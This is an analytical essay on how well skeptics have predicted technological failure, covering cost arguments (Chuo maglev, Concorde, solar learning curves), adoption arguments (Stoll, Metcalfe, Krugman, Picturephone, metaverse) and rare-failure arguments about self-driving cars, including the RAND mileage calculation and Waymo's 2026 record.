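The Chuo Shinkansen in Japan is the only long maglev line under construction. Trains will cover its first section, 286 kilometers from Tokyo to Nagoya and mostly in tunnels, in about 40 minutes. The operator, JR Central, is paying for the line and wants a second trunk route because an earthquake could close the existing Tokaido Shinkansen for a long time (JR Central 2025). A cost comparison leaves out that reason. The company's president said in 2013 that the maglev line alone would never pay for itself.

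The Japan Times reports that the estimated cost of the maglev line rose from ¥5.52 trillion to ¥7.04 trillion in 2021 and ¥11 trillion in October 2025. Higher prices for materials and labor account for ¥2.3 trillion of the latest increase, and difficult ground accounts for much of the rest.

The line will also miss its original opening date of 2027. The governor of Shizuoka Prefecture had blocked construction of the section there since 2017, partly out of concern that tunneling would reduce the flow of the Oi River. A new governor approved the work in July 2026. According to JST, Japan's science and technology agency, that section will take at least ten years, so the line cannot open before 2036. JR Central had promised a new schedule by the end of 2026, but *JR Tokai to Delay Release of Maglev Line Opening Schedule* (2026) reports that its president said in November that it would not be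 ready. A skeptic who had predicted that cost would keep the line from opening by 2027 would have been right about the date and the rising cost, but the delay was mainly caused by a dispute over water.

### Concorde and the American supersonic airliner

Supersonic airliners also worked but lost to a cheaper rival. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, expecting development to cost £150–170 million. It had cost more than £1 billion by the time the aircraft entered service in 1976, partly because of inflation. Airlines had taken options on more than 70 aircraft, but only Air France and British Airways bought any, and they had 14 between them.

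Concorde's rival was the Boeing 747, which entered service in 1970 with more than three times as many seats. Concorde used nearly three times as much fuel per seat. Much of that gap came from the drag added by shock waves, which form around an aircraft flying faster than sound, so building more Concordes would not have removed it. The same waves reach the ground as a sonic boom, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January of that year, nine months before the oil crisis began, so the crisis does not explain their decision.

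The American design, the Boeing 2707, was larger and faster than Concorde, and 26 airlines had reserved 122 aircraft. Critics attacked its noise, its possible effects on the atmosphere and its cost. The economist Milton Friedman argued that if the aircraft was worth building, Boeing would find it profitable without a subsidy. Congress ended the funding in March 1971, before either prototype was finished. Concorde's poor sales suggest that Friedman was right about this aircraft. Applied generally, though, his argument would also have ruled out the subsidies that helped make solar power cheap.

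Concorde flew until 2003, and British Airways made an operating profit on it for years, partly because the airline did not have to repay the development cost. No airliner has carried passengers faster than sound since, although the American company Boom flew a small supersonic test aircraft in January 2025.

### Solar power

In 1976 solar panels cost about $106 per watt in 2019 dollars. Skeptics who called them too expensive to supply the grid were right, and remained right for decades. A US government program aimed for 50 cents per watt, in 1975 dollars, by the mid-1980s. The industry reached that target only around 2010, but by 2019 the price had fallen to about 38 cents in 2019 dollars, less than a sixth of the target after inflation.

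Official forecasters had greatly underestimated how fast solar power would grow and how fast its cost would fall. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had about 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 percent a year, or 23 percent over ten years, and none exceeded 6 percent a year, or 46 percent over ten years. The cost actually fell by 15 percent a year, or 80 percent over ten years.

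The agency has said that its scenarios show where existing policies would lead and are not forecasts. Policies did change, as Germany subsidized demand and China expanded its factories. But the agency's projections were too low year after year, which gave it reason to question its method.

One alternative was the learning curve. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, described how the labor needed to build an airplane fell by a steady percentage each time total output doubled. Applied to cost, the formula is

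*C* = *C*₀*x*^(−*b*)

Here *C*₀ is the initial unit cost, *x* is cumulative production as a multiple of the starting amount, and *b* determines how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling, is 1 − 2^(−*b*). A learning rate of 20 percent means that *b* is about 0.32. After ten doublings at that rate, cumulative production has grown 1,024-fold and the unit cost has fallen to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, of its initial value.

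Solar power's cumulative capacity doubled quickly because it started so small. It was about 0.3 megawatts in 1976 and doubled about 21 times by 2019. The price fell from $106 to 38 cents, or about 24 percent per doubling. Fitting a curve to all the years in between gives a rate closer to 20 percent.

Maglev has no such prospect, because ten doublings from Shanghai's 30 kilometers would take about 30,000 kilometers of track, nearly two-thirds as much as all the high-speed rail China had built by the end of 2024. The Tokyo–Nagoya line will add about three and a half doublings, if the German and Japanese systems count as one technology. At a 20 percent learning rate, those doublings should roughly halve the cost, but the line's estimated cost has doubled.

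Even 20 percent is probably too high. In its report on the Hamburg–Berlin maglev line, the German government argued that the technical risk to the line's budget was limited because about 90 percent of the investment was for conventional work. That also left little of the cost for learning to reduce. If the other 10 percent had become 89 percent cheaper while the conventional work stayed the same price, the whole line would have cost only 9 percent less.

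### How well learning curves predict

Researchers test these formulas by making forecasts from the data available in some past year and comparing them with what happened. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas this way on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*. Wright's formula gave the best forecasts, closely followed by one that assumes a steady decline over time. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used data on 53 technologies to work out how errors grow as forecasts extend further into the future. Their method gives a range of likely costs, which a skeptic can use to estimate the probability that a new technology will be cheaper than its rival by a certain date.

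In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) took experts' past cost forecasts for six energy technologies, used such formulas to make forecasts from the same period, and checked both against costs in 2019. The formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often, and their middle estimates were closer, but both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. A skeptic who relied on either method would have been too pessimistic about cost, though less so with a learning curve than with expert opinion.

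The curves are subject to selection bias, since a technology needs years of production before anyone can plot its costs, and those that stay too expensive to sell leave little data. The curves alone also don't prove that building more makes things cheaper, because falling costs raise sales too. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, point out that when production grows at a steady rate, a learning curve and a steady decline over time give much the same forecast. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) separated the effects of experience and time by studying American military production in the Second World War, when orders depended on the war more than on price. They attributed about half the fall in costs to experience and half to the passage of time. A government that buys a technology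 to make it cheaper may therefore get a smaller effect than the curve suggests.

Learning rates also depend on what people are making. *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* (Malhotra and Schmidt, 2020) groups energy technologies by how complex they are and how much builders must adapt them to each site. Learning was fastest for simple, standard products such as solar panels and LED lamps, and much slower or absent for nuclear plants, which are complex and vary from site to site. A panel factory can try an improvement on the next batch and copy it everywhere within months, while a tunneling crew meets different ground each time, and years may pass before anyone can apply its lessons to another line.

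Budgets follow the same pattern. *How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) gives average cost overruns of 1 percent for solar projects, 13 percent for wind, 39 percent for rail and 120 percent for nuclear power. The estimate for Munich's maglev rose 84 percent before construction started, and the Chuo line's has risen 99 percent with at least ten years of work left. A skeptic with no knowledge of maglev technology could have predicted from the record of ordinary railways that both estimates would rise.

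### Brooks's rule

In *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018), Rodney Brooks proposed judging a technology differently, by how much practical experience it builds on and how much of the surrounding system already exists. He considers a technology a long way off if nobody has demonstrated it even in a laboratory, and still distant if there are only prototypes. If people already use versions of it at scale and the remaining changes are small, it may arrive fairly soon.

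Brooks rated electric cars and reusable rockets as relatively easy, and fusion power, flying cars and Hyperloop as hard. Electric cars were easier because carmakers already knew how to mass-produce parts such as brakes and windshield wipers, and drivers already had roads, insurance and licenses. His ratings have held up so far, although SpaceX was already landing and reusing rockets when he wrote.

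The rule also fits maglev and solar power. Maglev had a full-scale test track and thousands of successful runs, but every new line needed its own track, switches and stations. Solar panels could feed into the existing grid, and their makers could borrow methods from the computer chip industry.

Concorde is an exception to Brooks's test. It used existing airports, runways, pilots and air traffic control, and its makers had decades of experience with jet aircraft, so it should have been one of the easier cases. It succeeded as engineering but failed because each seat cost too much to fly, which the test does not measure. Japan's first Shinkansen is an exception in the other direction. It needed an entirely new line because Japan's older railways have narrower track, but it became one of the busiest railways in the world, and enough people traveled between Tokyo and Osaka to pay for it.

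The rule is also a poor guide to timing. Much of the system that solar power needed was in place in 1976, but panels took more than 30 years to become cheap. Electric cars could use existing roads in both China and the United States, but by 2025 they and plug-in hybrids made up about half of new car sales in China and only about a tenth in the United States. Price and government policy explain more of that difference than roads do.

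One of Brooks's own examples, a new system of internet addresses called IPv6, fits the argument from cost poorly. Engineers had fully defined it by 1996, and it could run over the same cables as the old system and needed little new equipment. But a network that switched gained little until other networks switched too. By the end of 2017, IPv6 carried between 2 and 20 percent of traffic, depending on where it was measured.

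## Arguments from what people will use: the internet, videophones and virtual worlds

A technology can work and be affordable but still fail because people do not want it. Skeptics who predict this compare the current product with how people manage without it, see too little reason to switch, and conclude that few people ever will. Their observations are often accurate, but the prediction can fail if the product, its price or the number of other users changes enough.

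### Stoll's essay, claim by claim

Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist, had been online for two decades and had caught a hacker before he attacked the excitement about the internet in Newsweek. His essay, "The Internet? Bah!", ran in the issue dated February 27, 1995, according to The 1995 Blog's *22 years after, 'Newsweek' takes red pen to flawed Internet column* (2017). Stoll was answering people who thought networks would empty the malls and make government more democratic. He did not predict that the internet would die after 1996, though The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995*, which reprints the essay, says he did.

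| Subject | Stoll's claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Online sales are tiny and stores will not become obsolete | About 16% of US retail sales were online in 2024 | Right about stores, wrong to imply that online shopping would not matter |
| Newspapers | No online database will replace the daily paper | Weekday circulation of US dailies fell from about 58 million in 1995 to about 21 million in 2022, including digital editions | Wrong for most readers |
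| Teaching | No CD-ROM can take the place of a competent teacher | US public schools employ more teachers than in 1995 | Right so far |
| Government | No computer network will change the way government works | Most Americans file their tax returns online | Wrong as worded, though networks have not clearly made government more democratic |
| Community | Online chat is a "limp substitute" for meeting friends | Billions of people use social networks | A judgment of value, so it has no score |

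Stoll wrote that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. That was plausible, since Amazon did not open until July 1995. He thought online shopping lacked a trustworthy way to send money and, more importantly, salespeople. Netscape, the maker of the leading web browser, released a system for encrypting data such as card numbers the same month his article appeared. Shoppers later managed without salespeople.

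Stoll made a similar mistake about reading and searching. He complained that nobody could take a laptop to the beach, and that he had spent 15 minutes on search results without finding the date of the Battle of Trafalgar. Both complaints were about 1995 technology, which was improving quickly. He also scoffed at the prediction by Nicholas Negroponte of MIT that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. Negroponte was right, although e-books took more than ten years to catch on.

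Stoll did best when he denied that computers would completely replace something. Elon University's *More from Clifford Stoll* quotes him doubting that working from home would replace offices, because he thought isolation would make workers less loyal. Americans now work about a quarter of their paid days at home, but offices still exist. Denials like this are fairly safe, since even a very successful technology rarely eliminates what came before it.

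Stoll wrote years later, "Wrong? Yep," which conceded more than he needed to. He explained that he had been trying to counter talk of the internet solving everyone's problems. His complaint that the internet was a "wasteland of unfiltered data" has held up better than his doubts about online shopping, but it was about the quality of what people would find there, not how many would use it.

### Metcalfe's collapse

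Robert Metcalfe argued almost the opposite, that the internet would fail because more people would use it than it could handle. He had developed Ethernet, a standard way of linking computers within a building. In a December 1995 InfoWorld column quoted by Elon University, he predicted that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996.

His main reason was the internet's limited capacity. It was already overloaded at times, and its basic protocols handled overload badly. In the passage in Elon University's database, he argued that heavier use would not bring in the money to build more capacity, because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee. He also expected investors to stop covering the industry's losses once they saw the 1995 results, and he expected security breaches to drive businesses away.

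Metcalfe later defined the disaster he had in mind as a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lost a billion hours. In the worst outage of 1996, at the online service AOL in August, they lost 118 million hours, about an eighth as many. In April 1997 he ate the column in front of about 1,000 people at a conference. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) told a mailing list of network engineers that he had been wrong about the gigalapse and that they had been lucky, but added, "I stand by my story."

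Several engineers answered Metcalfe on the list. Paul Vixie denied that luck was involved and said Metcalfe did not understand how well engineers predicted and managed growth, or how capacity and demand affect each other in a large network. When a link fills up, its owner has a reason to add capacity, and in the meantime the slow service discourages some use. Flat fees could also pay for growth as long as much of it came from new subscribers.

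Others objected to the word "collapse". Jerry Scharf wanted to keep it for a failure that spreads from one network to the next, as a blackout spreads through a power grid. Bradner (1997) similarly argued in *Was Bob a year too early?* that the internet is a collection of networks, so trouble in one is not the collapse of the whole. Kent England noted that the original column had never defined the disaster precisely, but he also warned that the internet's growth would eventually produce a gigalapse anyway. In October 2021 Facebook and its sister services went down for roughly six hours, cutting off about three billion users. Counting every user for every hour, that was about 18 gigalapses, yet the rest of the internet kept working.

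England scored all ten predictions in Metcalfe's column and counted four as correct. The score was generous, because one of the four was that internet users would drift back to television, which England himself said did not seem to be true. Another, that online commerce would not take off, was a fair description of April 1997 but did not hold for long.

### Krugman and the fax machine

Paul Krugman's comparison of the internet with the fax machine is genuine, unlike many famous bad predictions, and appeared in the magazine Red Herring in June 1998. Krugman (1998), in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, predicted that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" because "most people have nothing to say to each other", and that by about 2005 its effect on the economy would be no greater than the fax machine's.

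Krugman based his general skepticism about technology on *The Year 2000*, a book of forecasts by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. By his count, only about a third of their 100 "very likely" innovations had arrived, lower than the 45 percent that Albright's judges found. But he also noticed that the successes were mainly in information processing, which gave him a reason to expect more from the internet than from most inventions.

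The forecast about growth was wrong. The number of people online rose from under 200 million in 1998 to about a billion in 2005. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* gives that half of the forecast a zero but treats the half about the economy as more debatable.

Twenty-five years later, Krugman admitted the mistake about growth but argued that productivity figures supported the skeptics. Information technology had brought only a modest rise in productivity growth, from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, and he found no great boom over the full 25 years. He acknowledged that official figures leave out benefits such as free music on YouTube, but said they had left out earlier benefits too, such as cleaner air.

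This is a reasonable case against people who said the internet would transform the economy. But it does not justify the forecast, because Krugman was no longer comparing the internet with the fax machine but with much more important inventions, including the washing machine and those of 1870 to 1940. The internet could have had less effect than those and still far more than the fax machine. The date is also a problem because, by Krugman's own account, 2005 came near the end of the one period when information technology did speed up growth, so the internet's unimportance was unlikely to become clear then.

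### Network effects and slow starts

Krugman was attacking Metcalfe's law, which states that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of its size. With *n* users there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 users make 45 pairs and 100 users make 4,950. A product has a network effect if each new user makes it more useful to the others. Krugman was right that most pairs of people have nothing to say to each other, but a telephone becomes worth having once a person's own friends, relatives and customers have one.

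People may therefore refuse such a product only because too few others have it, and they can change their minds even if their tastes stay the same. The lack of other users can also keep a new product from spreading, because nobody wants to be among the first to join.

Adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve even for products without a network effect. It is slow while few people have seen the product, fast in the middle, and slow again when nearly everyone who wants it has it. In the simplest version, the ratio of owners to future owners grows by a constant factor each year. This ratio is *x*/(*K* − *x*), where *x* is the percentage of households that own the product and *K* is the percentage that eventually will. The table shows two hypothetical products that both start in 0.1 percent of households, with a ratio that doubles every year.

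| Year | Everyone will eventually buy (*K* = 100) | One household in 20 will (*K* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 51% | 4.8% |
| 15 | 97% | 5.0% |

Household ownership of the more popular product rises by an average of 0.6 percentage points a year over the first five years. A skeptic who extended that gain in a straight line would expect about 9 percent of households to own it in year 15, but 97 percent do. An enthusiast could be just as wrong about the other product, which grows sevenfold in the first three years but never gets past 5 percent of households. The two products are almost impossible to tell apart during those three years, so early sales alone aren't enough to predict eventual demand.

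### Mobile phones

In the best-known forecast of this kind, the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T around 1980 that there would be 900,000 mobile phone subscribers by 2000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* applies the number to the United States, but the newsletter So What? applies it to the whole world. Nobody seems to have published the original report, so the story is weak evidence.

A better-documented forecast supports much the same point. In early 1984 Donald Porter, marketing director of Telephone and Data Systems, said the US market would grow to over 2 million subscribers by the end of the century. According to RCR Wireless News' *25 YEARS* (2008), this seemed boastful at the time, when fewer than 50,000 people had signed up. The US had about 97 million subscribers in 2000 according to the same publication, and more than 100 million according to a White House report that year.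 Porter's forecast was too low by a factor of about 50, even though he was an optimist with a product to sell.

His number proved wrong in less than a decade. Anderson (1995), in *Competition in the Mobile Communications Industry*, told Congress that subscribers had risen from 340,000 in 1985 to 5.3 million in 1990 and over 25 million by February 1995. AT&T gave up its cellular business when the government broke up the company in 1984, and later paid around $12 billion for McCaw Cellular to re-enter the market.

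Early mobile phones gave forecasters little encouragement. A handset cost $3,000 and was the size and weight of a brick, and service cost more than $100 a month. *A Brief History of Mobile Communications* explains that digital processing later fitted three times as many calls into the same radio spectrum, which cut the cost per user to about a third. Phones also became small enough to carry everywhere, so a caller could reach a particular person instead of a particular car.

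Demand for mobile phones was visible long before that. Before cellular networks, each call tied up a radio channel across an entire city. As late as 1976, the Bell System's mobile network in New York had room for only 545 subscribers, according to FEE's *We Could Have Had Cell Phones 40 Years Earlier* (2017), and there were long waiting lists despite very high prices. The number of subscribers was limited by the supply of radio channels, so it didn't measure how many New Yorkers wanted a mobile phone.

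### The Picturephone

AT&T's Picturephone attracted far fewer customers than the company predicted. AT&T began selling the desktop video telephone in Pittsburgh in 1970 and predicted 100,000 subscribers nationwide by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* reports that a year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. By July 1974 it had five, according to AT&T's history, quoted by BizTech Magazine (2017). Nationwide, about 450 were in use in 1973, according to Engadget.

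For $160 a month, the customer got a black-and-white picture about five inches square and 30 minutes of calls. A network effect also worked against the service. With 33 sets in Pittsburgh and no long-distance service, each owner could call 32 others, and only four once the number of sets fell to five.

A. Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager who became a professor of communication, was the best-informed doubter. He had once been enthusiastic about the Picturephone and had designed the video booth in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In *Anatomy of a failure*, he called the Picturephone an impressive technical success that the market had rejected. He argued that technology and cost had little to do with the failure, since an ordinary call gave most people all they needed.

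In 1992, when AT&T was about to try again with a $1,500 color videophone, Noll described an informal poll he had been taking at his lectures. Some listeners wanted to see the person they were calling, but very few wanted to be seen, and a number would have paid extra not to have video (reprinted in NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*). *The Videophone* (Ackerman, Chen and colleagues, 1992) reported similar evidence from AT&T's own tests, in which people let a videophone ring 11 times on average before answering, while they fixed their hair and straightened their desks.

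The new model flopped, as Noll expected. But he had also written that there was "no need for face-to-face telecommunication". By April 2020, Zoom counted 300 million daily participants in its video meetings, including some people more than once. The pandemic had forced many of them to use it, but video calls remained common afterward.

Skeptics who said that the Picturephone or its 1992 successor would not sell should be counted as right, even though video calls succeeded decades later. AT&T spent about $500 million on the Picturephone and never got it back. Anyone who said that people would never want to see each other on a call was wrong. Video calling succeeded as a cheap or free extra on phones and computers that people had bought for other reasons, so callers no longer had to persuade friends to buy a special device. This also suggests that Noll underestimated the importance of cost.

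### 3D television and the metaverse

Television makers launched 3D sets in 2010, soon after the success of the film *Avatar*. Worldwide shipments rose from about 2 million that year to about 41 million in 2012, which looked like the steep part of an S-curve. But manufacturers were building 3D into many of their better sets, so the figure included people who simply wanted a good television. The American sports network ESPN closed its 3D channel in 2013, and LG and Sony, the last big makers of 3D sets, dropped the feature in 2017.

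In a letter that the critic Roger Ebert published in January 2011, the film editor Walter Murch argued that 3D would never work because viewers' eyes have to focus on the screen while turning inward or outward as if the object were nearer or farther away. In ordinary life, eyes always focus and converge at the same distance. A sharper or cheaper set could not fix this. Murch's conclusion was too strong for cinemas, which still sell tickets to 3D films, but people who doubted 3D television were right.

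The consumer metaverse has cost far more. Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021 to show its commitment to shared virtual worlds that people would enter mainly through headsets. The division responsible lost about $77 billion from 2021 through 2025, though some of that money went into smart glasses, which have sold better. Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users in late 2022, against an original goal of 500,000, according to internal documents reported by the Wall Street Journal. In early 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the division's jobs and refocused Horizon Worlds on phones.

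John Carmack, a consultant to Meta's headset business and its former technology chief, said in October 2021 that he had argued against every metaverse project at the company. He liked the idea of a metaverse but thought that setting out to build one was a poor way to get it, and that Meta should make specific products people wanted. Events have supported him so far. But Roblox, a platform of online games and worlds that mostly runs on ordinary screens, had more than 100 million daily users in 2025, so a skeptic who said that people do not want virtual worlds at all would be wrong.

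### Evans's test

The technology analyst Benedict Evans considers both "no one will want that" and "people said that about phones too" useless as predictions. He asks instead whether there is a foreseeable path to a better product, and what would have to change for people to use it. To test any argument from present habits, one can combine these questions and ask whether foreseeable improvements would remove people's reason for refusing the product.

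| Product | Main reasons for refusing it | Foreseeable path to removing them? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet, 1995 | Slow, hard to search, no trusted way to pay | Yes | Mass use |
| Mobile phone, 1984 | Price, size | Yes | Mass use |
| Picturephone, 1970 | Price, poor picture, few people to call | Not for many years | Failed |
| Videophone, 1992 | The same, and dislike of being seen | Yes, except for the dislike of being seen | Failed as a device, but video calls succeeded later |
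| 3D television, 2010 | Glasses, eye strain, few programs | Only for the programs | Failed |
| Headset worlds, 2021 | Price, weight, too little to do there | Yes for price and weight, unclear for the rest | Low use so far |

The test does well here, but a path is much easier to see in hindsight. The 1992 entry has the best evidence from the time. Ackerman and colleagues, a team of students, worked out that a copper phone line could carry 56 kilobits per second, while a broadcast-quality picture needed about 10,000. They saw that better compression and optical fiber, which could carry at least 100,000, would close the gap. They did not claim to know whether people would then want videophones, and in one of their four scenarios hardly anyone did.

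The videophone also shows a weakness in the test. Engineers could not remove people's dislike of being seen, so the test would have counted against video calls permanently. The dislike was real, and many people still turn their cameras off in meetings, but it mattered less than people had told Noll it would. People's opinions of a product they have hardly used are weak evidence of what they will do when it is free and their friends have it.

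Evans's partial answer is to judge the new capability rather than the use its sellers propose. Thomas Edison thought sound recording would be good for sermons, and a skeptic who doubted the demand for recorded sermons would have overlooked the demand for music. Similarly, the Picturephone's sellers had business calls in mind, while many people now use video calls to see their grandchildren. But promoters can describe almost anything as a new capability, including 3D pictures and virtual offices. Evans concedes that claims about what people will come to want are subjective and that nobody can prove them false in advance.

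His question about the path can also lead to wrong forecasts. In 2017 he wrote that voice interfaces had no path to becoming a general way of using computers, because they would have to answer any question a person might ask. He thought that would take general AI, which was "a few decades away" at best. Six years later, ChatGPT could answer spoken questions on almost any subject.

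## Arguments from rare failures: self-driving cars

Skeptics of self-driving cars doubted that a car that drove well in a demonstration could also handle the rare situations it would meet in daily service. Few doubted that people would want such cars. Demonstrations came early. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. In 1995, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98 percent of a trip across the United States while researchers worked the pedals. But the general public couldn't hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel until 2020, and then only in some suburbs of Phoenix.

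According to the argument from rare failures, this gap exists because so many different things can go wrong. In the invented example below, the groups of rarer problems contain more types of problem, so every group causes the same number of failures.

| How often each problem arises | Number of such problems | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10,000 miles | 10 | 1,000 |
| Once in 100,000 miles | 100 | 1,000 |
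| Once in 1 million miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Once in 10 million miles | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Fixing the ten most common problems cuts the failure rate from 4,000 to 3,000 per million miles. The next cut of the same size takes 100 fixes, and the one after that takes 1,000. Rare problems are also harder to find, since a car has to drive an average of 10 million miles to encounter any particular one of the rarest.

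In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, Brooks gave examples in 2017 from his neighborhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He once reached the end of his one-way street and found that construction had closed the only street he could legally turn into, so he had to break the law to get out. A self-driving car with no one inside would have to decide whether to do the same. On streets too narrow for passing, a driver stuck behind a stopped vehicle has to judge whether to honk. A gentle honk will move someone who is texting, but it is rude to a person helping a frail passenger out of a car. The psychologist Gary Marcus argues more generally in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes* that more complicated domains tend to produce more unanticipated outliers.

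The invented example is too pessimistic because it assumes that every problem needs its own fix. A car that brakes for any object in its path does not have to identify each one. A company can also limit where and when its cars drive, or let a car stop and get advice from a person.

Even a cautious general rule can fail in a rare case. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, which is sensible after most collisions, but the woman was underneath and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up the taxi business in December 2024.

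### The RAND calculation

Rare failures also make safety hard to prove. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. At the time, crashes killed 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven.

If the chance of a death in any one mile is *F*, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than *F*, a fleet has to drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate *F* would manage it only 5 percent of the time:

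*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3/*F*

If *F* is 1.09 per 100 million miles, *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would fail this test 95 percent of the time, because it would average three deaths in 275 million miles. A fleet twice as safe would still fail 78 percent of the time. A fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing the difference. Tests based on injuries or crashes require far fewer miles because both are more common than deaths.

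| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without the event to show a rate no worse | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the estimate of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with the binomial distribution. It makes little difference to the estimate of 11 billion miles either, because a fleet 20 percent safer than human drivers would have about 99 deaths over that distance, and the normal distribution is fairly accurate for numbers that large.

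A safety researcher raises a better objection in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. The calculation considers only a car's mileage and ignores the many precautions anyone would take before building one. The researcher and his colleagues prefer to ask how much road driving adds to engineers' existing confidence.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove self-driving cars safe by test-driving them before launch, and they recommended other kinds of testing along with pilot projects. They did not predict that the cars would be dangerous or late. A skeptic who quoted the 275 million miles as a reason the cars would never arrive was assuming that regulators would demand proof first. Regulators in Arizona and California did not, and the cars have since driven many of the miles with paying passengers.

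### What companies promised

Executives made many confident promises about self-driving cars between 2012 and 2019.

| Who and when | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within five years | Google's project, renamed Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, three years late |
| Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models on sale by 2020 | Missed |
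| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" by 2017 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | Almost none were |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in taxi services by 2021 | Missed, and Ford closed its joint venture with Volkswagen in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | Driverless taxis in large numbers in big cities in 2019 | Cruise began charging for rides in one city in 2022 and closed in 2024 |
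| Waymo, 2018 | 20,000 Jaguars, enough for a million trips a day, within a few years | About 51,000 trips a day in California in September 2026 |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |

Brooks recorded Musk's promises as Musk made them. He also keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017. In January 2026 Brooks reported that 18 of them had passed their deadlines and that none had come true, even late. That result depends partly on his strict definition of "self-driving", but several of the predictions would fail under any definition.

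Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, revised his expectations more than most. According to an article quoted by Brooks, Urmson once hoped driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son would not need a license. By 2019, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he expected a few hundred or a few thousand cars within five years and thought they would take 30 to 50 years to be everywhere. His five-year forecast was right, since Waymo had roughly 700 cars in 2024.

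### Waymo and its rivals in late 2026

Waymo is now far ahead of other American companies. In September 2026 it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo does not publish fleet sizes by city, but Herger cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Including other cities, Bloomberg's estimates total at least 3,600 cars, about twice an estimate from August 2025.

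Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, its busiest month there, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). But its cars drive nearly half their miles in the state without a passenger, which raises the cost of each ride. The service is still spreading. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that took about a week in October.

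The safety record on injuries looks good. By Waymo's count, its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, with about 90 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though Waymo did the analysis itself.

Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation suggested. By then, at least two people had died in crashes involving a Waymo car, in each case after another driver or rider hit the Waymo. Two deaths in 127 million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a sixth of the human rate to five times the human rate. Waymo's total has probably passed 275 million miles since then, but it can no longer pass the simplest RAND test, which allows no deaths.

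Rare situations still cause trouble. Waymo had to recall its software in December 2025 after its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin about 20 times. In May 2026 it stopped driving on freeways because of several safety incidents, and on July 4 its cars contributed to traffic jams that lasted for hours in San Francisco, according to Brooks.

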